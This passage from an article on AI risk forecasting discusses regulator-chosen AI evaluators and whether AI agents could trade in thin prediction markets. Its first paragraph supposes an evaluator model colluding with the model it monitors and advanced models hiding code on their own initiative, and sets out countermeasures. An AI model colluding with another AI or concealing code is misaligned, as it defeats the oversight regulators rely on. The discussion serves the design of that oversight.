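An evaluator might collude with the model it is monitoring, so Abaluck suggests using models from several developers and not telling the companies which ones regulators have chosen. Evaluators would run without outside network access to protect trade secrets. Companies that concealed information could face fines, lose their authorisation to train models or be prosecuted. He doubts that regulators could entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code on their own initiative.

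He also acknowledges that a high forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which action. For example, if the risk is 6% when one company continues its research, a pause by that company might lower it only to 5%, because its rivals would carry on. Regulators would need a forecast for each possible response, and those forecasts would depend heavily on the details.

### Could AI forecasters trade in neglected markets?

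Abaluck wants evaluators to use market prices as one input. He also suggests that AI companies run internal prediction markets and give employees money they must trade with. AI systems could do much of the trading that conditional markets lack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that hundreds of AI agents will bet on questions that no expert would now find worth the time. Its author paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, whereas a panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000.

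This would greatly reduce the subsidies needed. In the earlier market on one law, a sponsor had to risk up to $175,000 to make $2,000 of research profitable. If the research cost $8, the sponsor would risk at most about $700 by the same calculation. For the small error in a market with eight branches, the maximum loss would fall from $11.3 million to about $45,000.

But the cost of waiting doesn't fall. To earn that $8 on the single law, the AI's owner would have to stake about $300, which would earn $12 in a year at 4% interest elsewhere. To make the trade worthwhile, the exchange would have to pay interest on stakes. A larger subsidy wouldn't help, because the stake needed to correct the price grows as fast as the profit.

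Some evidence suggests that AI can find mispriced contracts. One of the founders of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. But such successes attract attention because they are unusual, and fast trading on short-term questions is very different from pricing a catastrophe decades away. Hundreds of agents built on a few similar models would also make many of the same mistakes, so if those models all underestimate AI progress, a market full of them could be as wrong as a single agent.
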